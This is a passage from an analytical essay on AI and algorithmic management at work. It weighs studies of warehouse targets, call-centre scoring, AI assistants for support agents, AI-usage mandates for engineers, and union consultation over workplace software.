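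The gap in injuries between warehouses can't show how much harm the rate system does, because Amazon's buildings also differ in size, use of robots and how busy they are, and some employers record injuries more fully than others. Changes within Amazon are more informative. In 2024, serious injuries rose from 770 in one week to 1,032 in the next, when Amazon held its Prime Day sale. More people work longer hours during a sale, which would raise the count even if the work were no more dangerous. But internal documents described in an earlier Senate staff report show that the injury rate, which adjusts for hours worked, also peaked in such weeks. Amazon was often short of staff at those times too, so the peaks are evidence of the effects of pressure in general, not of the rate system alone.

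### Scoring every call

Call-centre supervisors used to judge agents by listening to a few of their calls. Many employers now use sentiment analysis, software that estimates how speakers feel from their conversation and can cover every call. For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (2026), Pannini and Benassi surveyed more than 700 British call-centre workers in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives from eight call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents worked under constant voice recording, which typically includes sentiment analysis.

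Software that scores every call spares agents from being judged on an unlucky sample. Suppose an agent handles 500 calls a month and one in ten goes badly. A supervisor who listens to five of them has a 41% chance of hearing at least one bad call, which makes the agent look at least twice as bad as she is. Scoring every call can also reveal recurring problems, so that the employer can offer training.

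Scoring more calls doesn't correct an error that affects all of them. If the software takes three points off whenever it detects a particular accent, an agent with that accent will average three points too low, however many calls it scores. Some agents' scores had dropped without explanation after the software arrived, and several representatives suspected that it penalised some accents and put neurodivergent workers at a disadvantage. Managers and software developers usually assured workers that it analysed only the technical content of calls. Pannini and Benassi did not test the software, so the suspicion about accents remains unproven. An employer could test it by taking calls that human listeners rate equally and comparing the software's scores for agents with different accents.

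According to the representatives, sentiment measures can change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%, or £80 for someone with a £200 monthly bonus. Pannini and Benassi did not confirm the figure from pay records. It is also the largest effect that representatives mentioned, so the effect is probably smaller for most agents.

In some centres, agents can ask a manager to review a call that scored badly. Workers felt less negative about the software where they could challenge a score and a manager could correct it. The reviews may be the reason, but employers that allow them may also treat staff better in other ways. Reviews work best for obvious mistakes, such as a low score given to a polite agent because the customer was shouting. They are less likely to catch a small penalty for an accent, because no single score looks wrong.

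Managers in Amazon's warehouses can correct a worker's scores, but the worker may need to be on good terms with them to get this done. This shows why call-centre agents need a right to a review. Their managers may also be unable to explain a score, since many have only a limited understanding of how the software works.

It is harder to tell whether call scoring overrides agents' needs. Agents clearly need to know what their employer is judging them on. If employers withhold the criteria to stop agents from gaming the score, as Allegheny County did with its risk score, they are putting the target ahead of that need. But the vendor may never have given employers the criteria, in which case they bought a tool they do not understand.

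### Time limits for the people who train AI

Some people who work under such targets help build AI. Data workers rate search results, label examples and check the answers of AI models, usually for contractors that serve large technology companies. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on 15 interviews and a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, whose median wage was $15 an hour.

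Many of the raters' tasks come with an average estimated time. More than half of the workers given these times said they were often too short to do the task accurately. Even a correctly calculated average makes a poor limit. If ratings take three minutes on average, some will take two and others five, and the five-minute ones may be the ones that most need careful thought. A rater who gets three minutes for each rating must either rush the difficult ones or go over the limit. The packer who had 37 seconds for every box faced the same problem.

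These time limits can also harm the buyer, because rushed ratings make worse training data. AWU-CWA and TechEquity argue that workers' lack of control over their work leads to riskier AI systems, though a survey of workers can't measure the quality of those systems. Of the workers surveyed, 87% said they were regularly given tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. Workers also complained about unclear evaluation metrics. A worker who doesn't know how the client judges accuracy can't tell whether to slow down and risk missing the time limit or speed up and risk a mistake.

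The targets also leave out the time between tasks. Two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for something to do, and only 30% said they got paid when no tasks were available. Someone who works the median 29 paid hours at $15 an hour and waits another eight hours without pay earns $11.76 for each hour at the computer. The survey shows that these practices exist in the United States as well as in poorer countries, but it covered only 160 workers and was run by organisations that campaign for them, so it is not a reliable guide to the whole industry.

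### Strain and exhaustion

Similar complaints from warehouses, call centres and data work suggest that close measurement is stressful, but people with complaints are more likely to talk to researchers. Broader surveys can reduce this problem. Aloisi and De Stefano cite a recent study by Eurofound, the EU agency that researches working conditions, which links algorithmic performance monitoring to more job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family life.

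An association like this does not show that the software caused the strain. Employers may be more likely to install monitoring where the work is already fast and repetitive, and call-centre agents were under pressure long before software could analyse their tone of voice. A manager who sets harsh targets may also buy software to enforce them, and the targets might exhaust people even if a supervisor tracked their output by hand. Exhausted workers may also notice monitoring more and be more likely to report it.

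The association could also understate the harm. If monitoring exhausts some workers so much that they resign, a survey of current staff will miss them.

Researchers would learn more by questioning the same workers before and after an employer introduces monitoring, and comparing them with people in the same job at sites still without it. Large employers often introduce software one site at a time, so they could arrange this at little cost. The Project Soteria team offered a similar test in October 2020, when Amazon appeared to be considering cutting unpaid leave from 40 hours to 26. The team expected the cut to increase reported injuries by 25%, and offered to measure the effect if Amazon tried it at a few warehouses first.

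## Can the same tool raise output and serve the worker?

Employers who introduce software in stages can also find out when a tool helps the people who use it. Many tools probably do, because much of what slows people down at work also wears them out. A support agent who can't find an answer keeps the customer waiting, misses her target and may face the customer's anger. Software that finds the answer for her helps her, the customer and her employer.

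### Suggestions for customer support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents who answered technical questions by chat for an American software company. Most worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small businesses in the United States. The company gave some of the agents an assistant that used GPT-3, an early large language model, to suggest replies and link to technical documents. Only the agents saw the suggestions, and they could edit or ignore them. The developers had trained the assistant on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents, so beginners got something like an experienced colleague's advice.

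Most of the rollout happened in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Two trainers ran all the training sessions and the budget limited the number of users, so people on the same team got access in different months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in agents' results when they got the assistant with the change among agents who did not have it. Managers decided who went first and might have favoured strong agents, so the researchers repeated the analysis using the date when the first person on an agent's team got access. They found similar gains in speed.

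Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The gain was 30% among less skilled and less experienced agents, but close to zero among the most skilled, whose chats got slightly worse. With the assistant, agents two months into the job did as well as those with more than six months' experience who worked without it. Agents also seem to have learned from the assistant. When a technical fault interrupted its suggestions, they still did better than before they had it, which is evidence against deskilling, at least for beginners.

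The tone of customers' messages also improved by half a standard deviation, and their requests to speak to a manager, which came up in about 6% of chats, fell by almost a quarter. Among agents with less than six months' experience, the share who left fell from 25% to about 15%. This is the best sign that agents benefited, but it is weaker evidence than the results on speed. Managers may have given the assistant to people they expected to stay, and better results may have saved some beginners from dismissal.

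Agents also had slightly more chats open at a time, about 1.8 with the assistant compared with 1.7 before it, based on the study's averages. Chats became 8.5% shorter, but agents handled about 15% more of them per hour, and having more chats open at once accounts for more than a third of that rise. Handling more chats at once may be easy when software drafts the replies, or it may be tiring.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay, how many agents the company later employed or whom it hired. They estimate that the company could have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work. They therefore show that the assistant raised output and probably made the job more pleasant, but not that agents kept a share of the gain.

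### A randomised trial at Alibaba

Alibaba tested a similar assistant on Taobao, its shopping platform, in early 2024. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,940 agents with less than a year's experience who dealt with refunds, exchanges and late deliveries. The company randomly chose 2,895 of them to have the assistant for four weeks. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents could ignore the suggestions, and used them in only about a fifth of chats.

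Agents with access to the assistant identified problems 7.9% faster, though whole chats were only 1.1% shorter. Customers rated these agents 0.04 points higher on a five-point scale but came back with the same problem just as often. Ni and colleagues point out that the company's rules on what agents could offer had not changed. An agent who wanted to put things right for a customer may have needed more authority, which the assistant couldn't give her.

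Ratings rose by an estimated 0.81 points for the fifth of agents rated lowest before the trial, and fell by 0.28 points for the fifth rated highest. Chance may explain part of both changes, because unusually low or high ratings tend to move back towards the average, with or without new software. Comparing each group with similar agents in the control group should correct for this. However, the estimated gain for the lowest group is almost the same as the unadjusted rise in its ratings (0.80), so the correction seems to have removed very little.

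Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant led the best agents to switch between customers more often. When these agents used it, they spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly later in the conversation, although the evidence for the longer absences is statistically weak. About half of their switches took them to a chat where they were still working out the customer's problem. If this explanation is right, they used the time they saved to do more work. In a follow-up survey, the highest-ranked agents liked the assistant less than the two lowest-ranked groups did.

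The trial mainly measured the service, so it is much better evidence about customers' experience than about agents' working lives. Alibaba gave the assistant to everyone the day after the trial ended, which ruled out a longer comparison.

Less experienced workers also gained the most in two other field studies. Ni and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhang and Narayandas in which AI suggestions sped up agents' replies and improved customers' mood. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of taxi drivers in which software that suggested routes where they were likely to find passengers cut their search time by 5%. Drivers who live on fares earn nothing while searching, so this gain goes directly to them.

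### Steadier hours in Gap stores

An older experiment started from workers' needs and measured the effect on sales. Until 2015, the clothing retailer Gap used on-call shifts, which managers could cancel a few hours before the start. Gap then ended the practice in all its American stores and required managers to publish schedules two weeks ahead. CNNMoney's *Gap gets rid of 'on call' shifts* (2015) reports that this followed letters from New York's attorney general to Gap and 12 other companies, so goodwill was not the only motive.

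Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018) ran a randomised experiment in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago, reported in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*. In 19 of the stores, managers tried to give people the same shifts each week and told some part-timers to expect at least 20 hours, without guaranteeing it. Staff could swap shifts through an app without asking a manager, and some stores got extra staff at set times. The other nine stores made none of these changes.

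Over 35 weeks, median sales in the 19 stores rose by 7% and sales per hour of work by 5%. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* describes a later analysis that found a smaller rise in sales, 3.3%, and a 1.8% saving in labour. The first analysis put the extra revenue at $2.9 million and the cost of the extra staff at about $31,200. Even with half that revenue, the experiment would still seem well worth its cost, although the researchers did not count managers' time. They also changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the results how much of the gain came from steadier shifts.

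Gap's scheduling software had not accounted for the costs of unstable hours. Experienced staff were more likely to stay in the 19 stores, and managers said that people with regular shifts knew where to find things. Customer traffic explained only 30% of the weekly variation in paid hours. Managers blamed much of the rest on headquarters, which changed deliveries, promotions and executives' visits at short notice. They also said that headquarters had discouraged them from changing the software's schedules. Some people at headquarters attributed the managers' complaints to "emotional scheduling", an idea that software vendors had promoted. Headquarters did not know that, in this case, its target was largely compatible with the workers' need for predictable hours.

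The workers' gains were modest. Managers or staff still changed 41% of shifts by at least 15 minutes, compared with 46% without the new practices. The 77 people promised at least 20 hours a week went from an average of 21 to 26, but the average worker got no extra hours. In spring 2016, staff in the 19 stores worked about 90 minutes a week less than staff in the other nine. Some had given up shifts by choice through the app, but 48% of part-timers in the 19 stores wanted more hours, so part of Gap's saving on labour was income that these workers would have liked to earn.

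Gap did not keep all of the changes, even though sales were higher. When the study ended, it cut workers' notice of their shifts from two weeks to ten days, except in stores where San Francisco's law applied. Near the end of the experiment, it had also begun to judge managers more heavily on keeping to their payroll budgets. Shyft, which sells a shift-swapping app, says that Gap's parent company began to roll out stable scheduling after the study and deployed the app in 2,450 stores. Even if this is true, a shop assistant with the app can still get less notice of shifts than during the experiment.

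### Advice and orders

The chat assistants gave advice, which a good agent could ignore when she knew better. Some of the workers Lee and colleagues interviewed used software that directed their work. A crew member at a multinational chain said that someone came in to check whether staff were following the system. Staff would comply for a while and then go back to working as they preferred. He also wondered why the software kept one colleague "always, always at the bar". Explaining a single day's assignment would not have answered him, because he was complaining about a pattern over many shifts.

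Advice can turn into an order without any change to the software. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that anyone who disagreed with the system's recommendation had to explain themselves to the team, but accepting it required no explanation. A useful check is whether rejecting a suggestion takes more effort or carries more risk than following it.

But workers have to follow the output of some tools. A supply chain analyst complained to Lee and colleagues that people who ignored the system's output disrupted everyone else's work. A shop also can't stay open if everyone treats the schedule as optional. Such tools can still serve workers. Ni and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bai and others, which found that assigning work by algorithm can raise productivity when workers think the process is fair. In the Gap experiment, staff still had to turn up for their shifts, but the shifts changed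 less often and staff could swap them.

Who sees the data also matters. Customers and colleagues never saw the chat assistants' suggestions, but both companies recorded whether agents used them, and the researchers relied on those records. A manager with the same records could demand that agents follow the suggestions more often. At Alibaba, this might have made the best agents' service worse. At the American company, top agents followed the suggestions more closely over time even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats.

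The American agents already had targets for speed and problems resolved, and managers estimated that performance bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay. A tool can evidently help people in a closely measured job. But this assistant helped agents meet existing targets, whereas call-scoring software adds a new score that managers can use against them. When managers also use a tool for discipline, workers have a reason to protect their record instead of learning.

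None of these studies varied such features one at a time, so the claim that the features matter is an inference from a few workplaces. An employer could test whether managers' access to usage records matters by giving two groups of agents the same assistant and letting managers see only one group's records.

### When the target rises

Even a helpful tool may stop benefiting workers if managers raise the target. Suppose an agent handles six chats an hour, one after another, at ten minutes each. She earns $12 an hour plus a $3 bonus for averaging at least six chats. A tool then shortens each chat to 8 minutes 20 seconds, which saves her ten minutes an hour.

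| | Before the tool | With the tool, target of 6 | With the tool, target of 7.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats per hour | 6 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Minutes spent on chats | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Free minutes | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Pay per hour | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| Pay per chat | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.08 |

If the target stays at six, the agent keeps all the saved time. If it rises to 7.2, the employer gets 20% more output for the same pay, and on these figures she is no better or worse off. But if the ten minutes the tool saved were the restful part of each hour, such as waiting for a search to finish, her work has become more intense. A target of 6.6 would split the gain, with 10% more output for the employer and five free minutes for her.

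The higher target does more harm to a worker the tool doesn't help. An experienced colleague who already handled seven chats an hour used to earn the bonus easily. If the tool doesn't make him faster, he misses the new target and loses a fifth of his pay. This is a realistic danger, since the most skilled agents gained little from the American assistant.

Managers told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that agents may have earned larger bonuses with the assistant, but that these gains might not last. They said it was common practice to adjust targets when too many agents were hitting them. Their remarks are good evidence that call-centre managers do this, but they don't show how often a new tool leads to higher targets or how much of the gain workers lose. Researchers could measure both using employers' records of targets, output and bonuses before and after a launch. At Amazon, targets can rise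 without a manager deciding to raise them, because the company compares workers with what their colleagues achieve.

Economists call this a ratchet effect, and it can hurt the employer too. An agent who expects a higher target has reason to keep handling six chats an hour and hide the ten minutes she saves, as Noble's machinists held back output for fear of a rate cut. The employer then pays for the tool and sees no improvement. If the employer promised to leave the target alone for a year or two, and she believed it, she would have less reason to hide the gain.

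The employer can also benefit from the productivity gain without changing the target. Qin and Cheon explain that, in Marx's account, employers profit both from making people work faster and from productivity gains that make labour cheaper across the economy. A support company could keep its targets and employ fewer people. In an industry where about 60% of agents leave each year, it could cut its workforce by 12% in under three months by not replacing those who leave. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that better service might encourage more customers to ask for help, so the company might need just as many agents or more.

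The assistant could also make experienced agents easier to replace, because beginners catch up with them sooner. Those agents wrote many of the chats used to train the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that employers may need to reward people for such contributions, which would give the best agents a share of the gains from a tool that does little to improve their work.

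## Is low status the cause?

Customer support has little prestige, yet the chat assistants at the American software company and at Alibaba helped many of the agents who used them. Low status therefore doesn't guarantee a bad tool, but Kawakami and colleagues argue that it makes one more likely because low-status workers have less power to refuse. A worker with little standing may risk her job by refusing a tool, so she uses it even if it is bad, and the developer loses no business and has no reason to find out what she needed. When workers have enough standing to ignore a bad tool, the developer has to learn what would make them use it.

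### Doctors, judges and teachers

Doctors are the main example. Academics and hospitals spent decades and millions of dollars on software to support medical decisions, often without consulting doctors, who then ignored it. Kawakami and colleagues argue that this pushed developers to study what doctors wanted. *Unremarkable AI* (Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman, 2019) reported that almost all such tools had failed in practice, and that earlier researchers blamed their poor fit with clinicians' work. Yang and colleagues designed a tool that automatically prepares slides for clinicians' decision meetings, with a machine-generated prognosis included. Their field evaluation suggested that clinicians were more likely to come across such a tool and accept it.

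This sequence fits the argument but doesn't prove that refusal caused the new interest in doctors' needs. An hour of a doctor's time costs a hospital far more than an aide's, so a developer has more to gain by helping doctors, whether or not doctors can refuse.

For judges, Kawakami and colleagues rely on *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023), which reports interviews with 15 Pennsylvania judges about a tool the state's courts introduced in July 2020. The software estimates a defendant's risk of reconviction. If the risk is low or high, the judge sees only the words "Additional Information", a prompt to consider ordering a background report before sentencing. Only two of the judges consulted the tool regularly, and neither could recall it affecting a decision to order a report. The judges who agreed to an interview probably knew more about such tools than most judges, which strengthens the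 evidence that judges rarely use this one.

Pruss did not attribute this to judges' status. Judges had settled habits about ordering reports, and nearly half found the reports unhelpful. Many barely knew the tool existed. One doubted that the county used it and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check. Kawakami and colleagues claim that judges can ignore scores "without fear of employment consequences". This is plausible, but job security may protect judges more than public esteem does. One judge told Pruss they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot", and no manager can dismiss an elected judge for ignoring a score.

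Judges also didn't get a better tool by ignoring this one, at least by the time of the study. Over half wanted other information, such as how different sentences affect reoffending. But the state's sentencing commission had built the tool because a 2010 law required one, and the commission could satisfy the law even if no judge used the tool. Activists, lawyers and academics had more influence on the design than judges did. After these critics objected, the commission stopped showing judges the risk scores, which made the tool less useful to judges. Refusing to use a tool therefore gives developers an incentive to improve it only if they need people to use it.

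Probation officers, who have lower status than judges, had less protection from the tool. They prepare background reports, and they objected that it would add to the work of overwhelmed departments. The commission went ahead without giving them more resources. One officer had feared "a flood of cases", which never came because judges ignored the prompts. Judges could protect themselves in this way, but probation officers depended on what judges did.

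Social workers in Allegheny County were less free to ignore a score than child welfare teams in the Colorado county, which could disregard a similar score from the same developers. The Colorado county had chosen a different rule, and nothing suggests that social workers have higher status there.

Teachers are a harder case for the theory. Some stopped using AI tutors, which should have given developers the same incentive as doctors' refusals did. Kawakami and colleagues reply that teachers often got the blame instead. Status may matter most here, if people blame the software when doctors refuse to use it but blame teachers for doing the same.

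However, the reply makes the theory harder to refute, because it now predicts bad tools for low-status workers whether or not they can refuse them. Testing the theory would require comparing how developers explain low use by doctors with how they explain low use by teachers, which none of these studies did.

### Other explanations

Tight public budgets may contribute to the problem, but they can't explain all of it. Public money pays for most of the work of social workers, aides and teachers, so low status isn't all they have in common. A tight budget could lead any agency to buy a tool that saves money and to skimp on its design. But Pennsylvania's judges are also on the public payroll, and they were free to ignore their tool. Amazon is not short of money, and it still refused to relax its warehouse targets.

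Employers can also press harder on people they can easily replace. This explanation fits warehouse pickers better than child welfare workers, whose agencies bought risk scores partly because they were short of staff. The shortage should have given those workers some bargaining power, but they did not get a say in the Allegheny tool's design.

Targets seem to squeeze the parts of a job that are easy to measure, such as the minutes of a care visit. It is less clear that ease of measurement explains whose jobs are squeezed, because AI tools can record their own use, so an employer can set a usage target even where the work is hard to measure.

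Union strength is a better-supported explanation than low status. The machinists Noble studied had more control over their machines at Kongsberg, where the union was powerful, than at Lynn. Occupational status can't explain that difference, because both groups were machinists, but other differences between the factories might.

The simplest alternative explanation is that most of the tools were poor. If almost all decision-support tools failed among doctors, low status can't be the main reason such tools fail, and could only explain what happens afterwards. Kawakami and colleagues themselves cite research in which radiologists, judges and social workers frequently ignored AI tools that did not fit how they made decisions.

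Some of these explanations may describe how status works, rather than being alternatives to it. If people think anyone can do an aide's job, agencies can pay aides little and replace them with untrained workers. A researcher who compared only occupations whose workers were equally easy to replace would then remove part of the effect of status. High status can give workers the power to refuse, but so can ownership, elected office, scarce skills and a strong union.

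### Which cases get written up

Kawakami and colleagues built their theory on three occupations they already knew, and did not study a matching set of high-status occupations in the same depth. So their cases can't show whether tools fail more often in devalued work.

Failures also attract more attention than successes. Suppose 40 of every 100 workplace tools fail, whatever the occupation. If researchers and journalists write about half of the failures and a tenth of the successes, they will describe 20 failures and 6 successes. Someone who read everything they wrote would conclude that 77% of tools fail.

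However, some harm to aides probably goes unrecorded because few researchers have evaluated tools after aides started using them, while journals have published many complaints from doctors over decades. Counting published failures in each occupation would therefore partly measure which workers researchers choose to study.

### Pressure on well-paid workers

Well-paid professionals can also have little say over which AI tools they use and little freedom to refuse them. *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (Cha, Wieczorek and Wong, 2026) reports on workshops held in 2025 with 15 user experience (UX) designers, who plan how people interact with products such as apps and websites. The designers used AI mainly to save time, and one said it made them "10 times better". But managers made most decisions about formal adoption, and designers felt that managers often put efficiency and business value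 ahead of designers' needs. One complained that the business wanted AI to generate screen designs even though the results were "currently trash". Another, who managed a team, described having to "push" colleagues who objected to AI on ethical grounds.

The designers also did patchwork, such as repeated prompting and checking for errors, which assessments of the tools often left out. Cha and colleagues had participants choose from hypothetical scenarios that included an AI mandate from above, so the study itself partly prompted the discussion of pressure from managers. But they also interviewed nearly all of the designers about what had happened in their own jobs. Fifteen people are too few to show how common such pressure is, but their complaints resemble those of aides and teachers.

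Software engineers face stronger pressure to use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Shopify made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. The paper studies a software company whose chief technology officer set engineers a target in June 2025 of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. Merged pull requests are proposed code changes that the company has accepted.

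| | Before the target (early 2025) | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |

Pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Activity outside working hours rose from 7% to 11%. The company's measure of success included the extra code but not the extra load on reviewers. The researchers did not ask developers what they needed, so the study doesn't establish that the company's target overrode those needs. The company also seems to have let some developers refuse, since 113 of the 564 in the main analysis never used either of the two tools it tracked, though some of them may have left before the target began.

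In a survey of 1,000 developers by the technology company Adaptavist, 52% said that, to meet their employer's expectations, they used AI more than necessary. In the same survey, 47% said their employer judged them on how much they used AI rather than on the quality of their work, and 37% worried about losing their job if they did not use it (Sugue, 2026, *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure*). *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a preliminary study of software professionals, found that apparent gains from AI could lead to demands for more output and shorter deadlines, although some participants reported no difficulty with AI.

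Workers who can't refuse openly may pretend to comply. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send an internal AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. It found that 31% of the queries were repeated or unrelated to work. The company later revised the scheme and lowered the target to 100. Queries fell by 30%, and repeated or irrelevant ones made up about 90% of the fall. Monthly sales per sales employee rose by 7%, so the higher target probably wasted the company's time as well as its employees'.

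Amazon's software engineers also inflated a number, much like the warehouse worker who scanned one book ten times. The company shut down an internal leaderboard of AI use because of "tokenmaxxing", in which staff run up their AI use to look good. However, *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that AI use still counts under the company's revised guideline for the role.

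### Doctors can still say no

Doctors seem to have kept more freedom. Many now use AI scribes, which draft medical notes from a recording of the consultation. PHTI's *Adoption of AI in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025) reports that some doctors use scribes heavily, while others tried one and stopped. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a study in which only 32% of more than 1,800 clinicians with scribes used them in at least half of their visits. Lewis's *Before AI scribes become mandatory, medicine should look at the black box* (September 2026) still treated compulsory scribes as something to prepare for.

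AI scribes are also good evidence for the incentive argument, because they relieve doctors of paperwork and many doctors want them. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Why Sanford Health would have a 'riot'*, a medical officer jokes that clinicians would riot if the health system took scribes away. But he also wonders when it will become irresponsible for doctors not to use AI. *Hattiesburg Clinic doctors say ambient AI lowers stress, burnout* (Robeznieks, 2024) reports that doctors at the Mississippi clinic are free to work without a scribe. They own and govern the clinic, so their freedom may have little to do with public esteem.

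Employers could make scribes hard to refuse without requiring them. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco found that doctors who volunteered to use scribes early handled 2.8% more visits a week. According to MGMA's *Are AI tools making clinicians more productive*, which reports a May 2026 poll of medical practice leaders, these leaders now ask whether AI tools help practices see more patients and capture more revenue. If a practice raised everyone's patient quota to match what scribe users can manage, a doctor who preferred to write her own notes would have to work longer to keep up.

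### What is left for status to explain

Employers also impose AI targets on well-paid workers, as the pressure on engineers shows. The Colorado teams and the support agents show that people in less prestigious jobs can get useful tools and the freedom to ignore them. Low status is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the problem, though it may make the problem more likely or more severe.

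Workers' status might explain how quickly employers correct a bad target. The medical-device company halved its quota and Amazon dropped its leaderboard, while Allegheny's screeners got dismissive replies and Amazon brought back speed write-ups in its warehouses. But cost is an equally good explanation. Pointless AI queries can raise the employer's bill, and The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) links the change of approach to rising costs. By contrast, an agency loses almost no money when an aide fills in a second timesheet to protect herself.

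The harm also differs. An engineer who sends pointless queries wastes part of a well-paid day, but an aide whose app loses the record of her hours may wait two weeks for her wages. Low pay is enough to explain why that delay hurts her more. To show that status matters apart from pay, researchers would have to find that employers or developers treat the same complaint differently depending on who makes it.

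### Testing status directly

A hospital could introduce one AI note-taking program to doctors, nurses and nursing assistants at the same time. Researchers would randomly assign each ward to make the program either optional or mandatory for everyone. The hospital would pay the vendor for each note, so that refusals cost the vendor money. For a year, researchers would record staff's requests for changes, what the vendor did about them, and whether managers raised anyone's workload. They would also randomly vary the job title the vendor sees on each request.

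| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Power to refuse | The vendor meets more requests from wards where staff may decline, whatever their job |
| Status | The vendor meets a request more often when it carries a doctor's title |
| Ease of measurement | Managers raise workloads most where they can count the work most easily |
| Ease of replacement | Staff in jobs with many unfilled vacancies get more of their requests met |
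| Poor technology | All occupations report the same faults and refuse at similar rates |

Testing the effects of unions or public budgets would require comparing public and private hospitals, with and without unions. Studying nurses would be especially informative because they hold professional licences and are often hard to replace, but usually have less say than doctors.

A cheaper experiment could test the argument about blame. Researchers would show developers the same account of someone abandoning a tool, but tell half of them that the person is a doctor and the rest that the person is a teacher or an aide. They would then ask each developer whether to change the software or retrain the user.

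## Do consultation, bargaining and law change the tools?

The operators at Kongsberg could rewrite their machines' programs partly because their union had prepared for computers. In the early 1970s, the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union commissioned the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard and his colleagues to find out how new systems would affect its members. The researchers had planned to write a report but came to think it would change little, so they helped union members in several workplaces, including Kongsberg, study the systems themselves and decide what to demand. This work led to "data agreements", contracts that gave unions information about new systems and a say in how employers introduced them.

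### Designing with a union

Unions in Sweden and Denmark backed similar projects later in the decade. The researchers learned that once a product was finished, a union could do little more than delay its purchase or change how managers used it. Vendors had designed almost all the software on the market for managers.

The UTOPIA project, which began in 1981, therefore tried to create an alternative. Researchers worked with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union, whose members laid out newspaper pages, a skilled job that computers were about to change. The group built mock workstations from materials such as cardboard and plywood. Graphic workers acted out their work at these mock-ups, noticed what was missing and changed the design before anyone had written a program. Their requirements went into a page make-up system that a Swedish company developed and tried out at the newspaper Aftonbladet.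 The system never sold widely, so UTOPIA had much more influence on design methods than on newspapers.

Norwegian researchers took a similar approach to nursing, which is done mostly by women. In the Florence project, which began in 1983, they worked with hospital nurses and built a small system for the nurses' daily work on a ward.

Workers in these countries could do more than give opinions, because most belonged to unions and the law backed them. Norway's Working Environment Act of 1977 gave employees a right to take part in designing the systems they worked with. Sweden's Co-determination Act of 1976 required employers to negotiate before making major changes, though the employer could still decide if the talks failed.

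Researchers elsewhere, especially in the United States, adopted the workshops and mock-ups under the name participatory design, but they could not easily reproduce the unions and laws that had supported these methods. The designer's client was now usually the employer, who could choose which workers took part and ignore what they said. Testing a mock-up can show that a countdown makes attendants anxious, but it doesn't give them the power to make the hotel remove it.

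### Participation washing

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss, Awomolo and Forlano warned of "participation washing", in which an organisation involves people to make a system look legitimate without giving them real influence over it. They also pointed out that people who label data for a model participate in its design, often without recognition or fair pay.

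One way to detect participation washing is to ask what the organisation would have done if the workers had said no. Allegheny's screeners got the type of allegation added to the risk score, but their objections to long-term prediction did not change what the score predicted.

Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto argue that including workers' views in design "without assurances of benefits" achieves less than policies that shift power to workers. Their 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, *Last Place in the AI-First Economy*, draws on existing research and on interviews with 21 experts, many from labour and civil society organisations. It does not compare tools that workers helped design with and without such assurances, so the argument rests on experience rather than measurement.

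The argument is persuasive when the target conflicts with the worker's need. Mateescu and colleagues stress that workers seldom control how employers define efficiency. They report that companies such as Amazon simulate warehouse operations with artificial data and use the simulations to design performance benchmarks. If Amazon consulted a picker about her scanner's screen, she would still have no influence over a benchmark created that way.

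When an employer's target and its workers' needs are compatible, consultation can help even without a guarantee. US West's managers adopted a design that suited the telephone operators because the design also saved time. But employers have less reason to keep a design once it conflicts with their target, and a guarantee would matter then. One such guarantee would be a promise to leave the support agents' target unchanged for a year or two.

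### An experiment in three German firms

Milanez (2025), in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, tested for the OECD whether consultation could benefit both employers and workers. Workers from three German manufacturing firms took part in a laboratory experiment with a simulated algorithmic management system. Changes to the simulation affected the firm's productivity and the quality of workers' jobs. Workers, managers and works council representatives then consulted each other about the design.

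The participants agreed on a design that they judged would preserve the firm's productivity gains and improve job quality. Aloisi and De Stefano make the stronger claim that consultation "preserved productivity gains", but the finding is about what participants thought of a simulated system, not output in a working factory.

Their judgement is still some evidence, because managers had reason to object to a design they thought too expensive, as did works council representatives to one that would wear people out. But both sides may have been too hopeful, since nobody had to meet a delivery date with the agreed system or work under it for a year. In a real factory, managers could also tighten the settings after the consultation ended.

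Milanez recommends repeating the experiment with more participants and in other industries and countries. Repeating it in other countries is particularly important because German managers are used to negotiating with people who can delay a purchase. The same conversation might go differently in a home care agency whose aides have no such power.

### What a works council can block

A works council is an elected body of employees with legal rights to information, consultation and, on some matters, consent. In Germany, the strongest of these rights come from Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, under which an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce a technical system that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with an independent chair decides.

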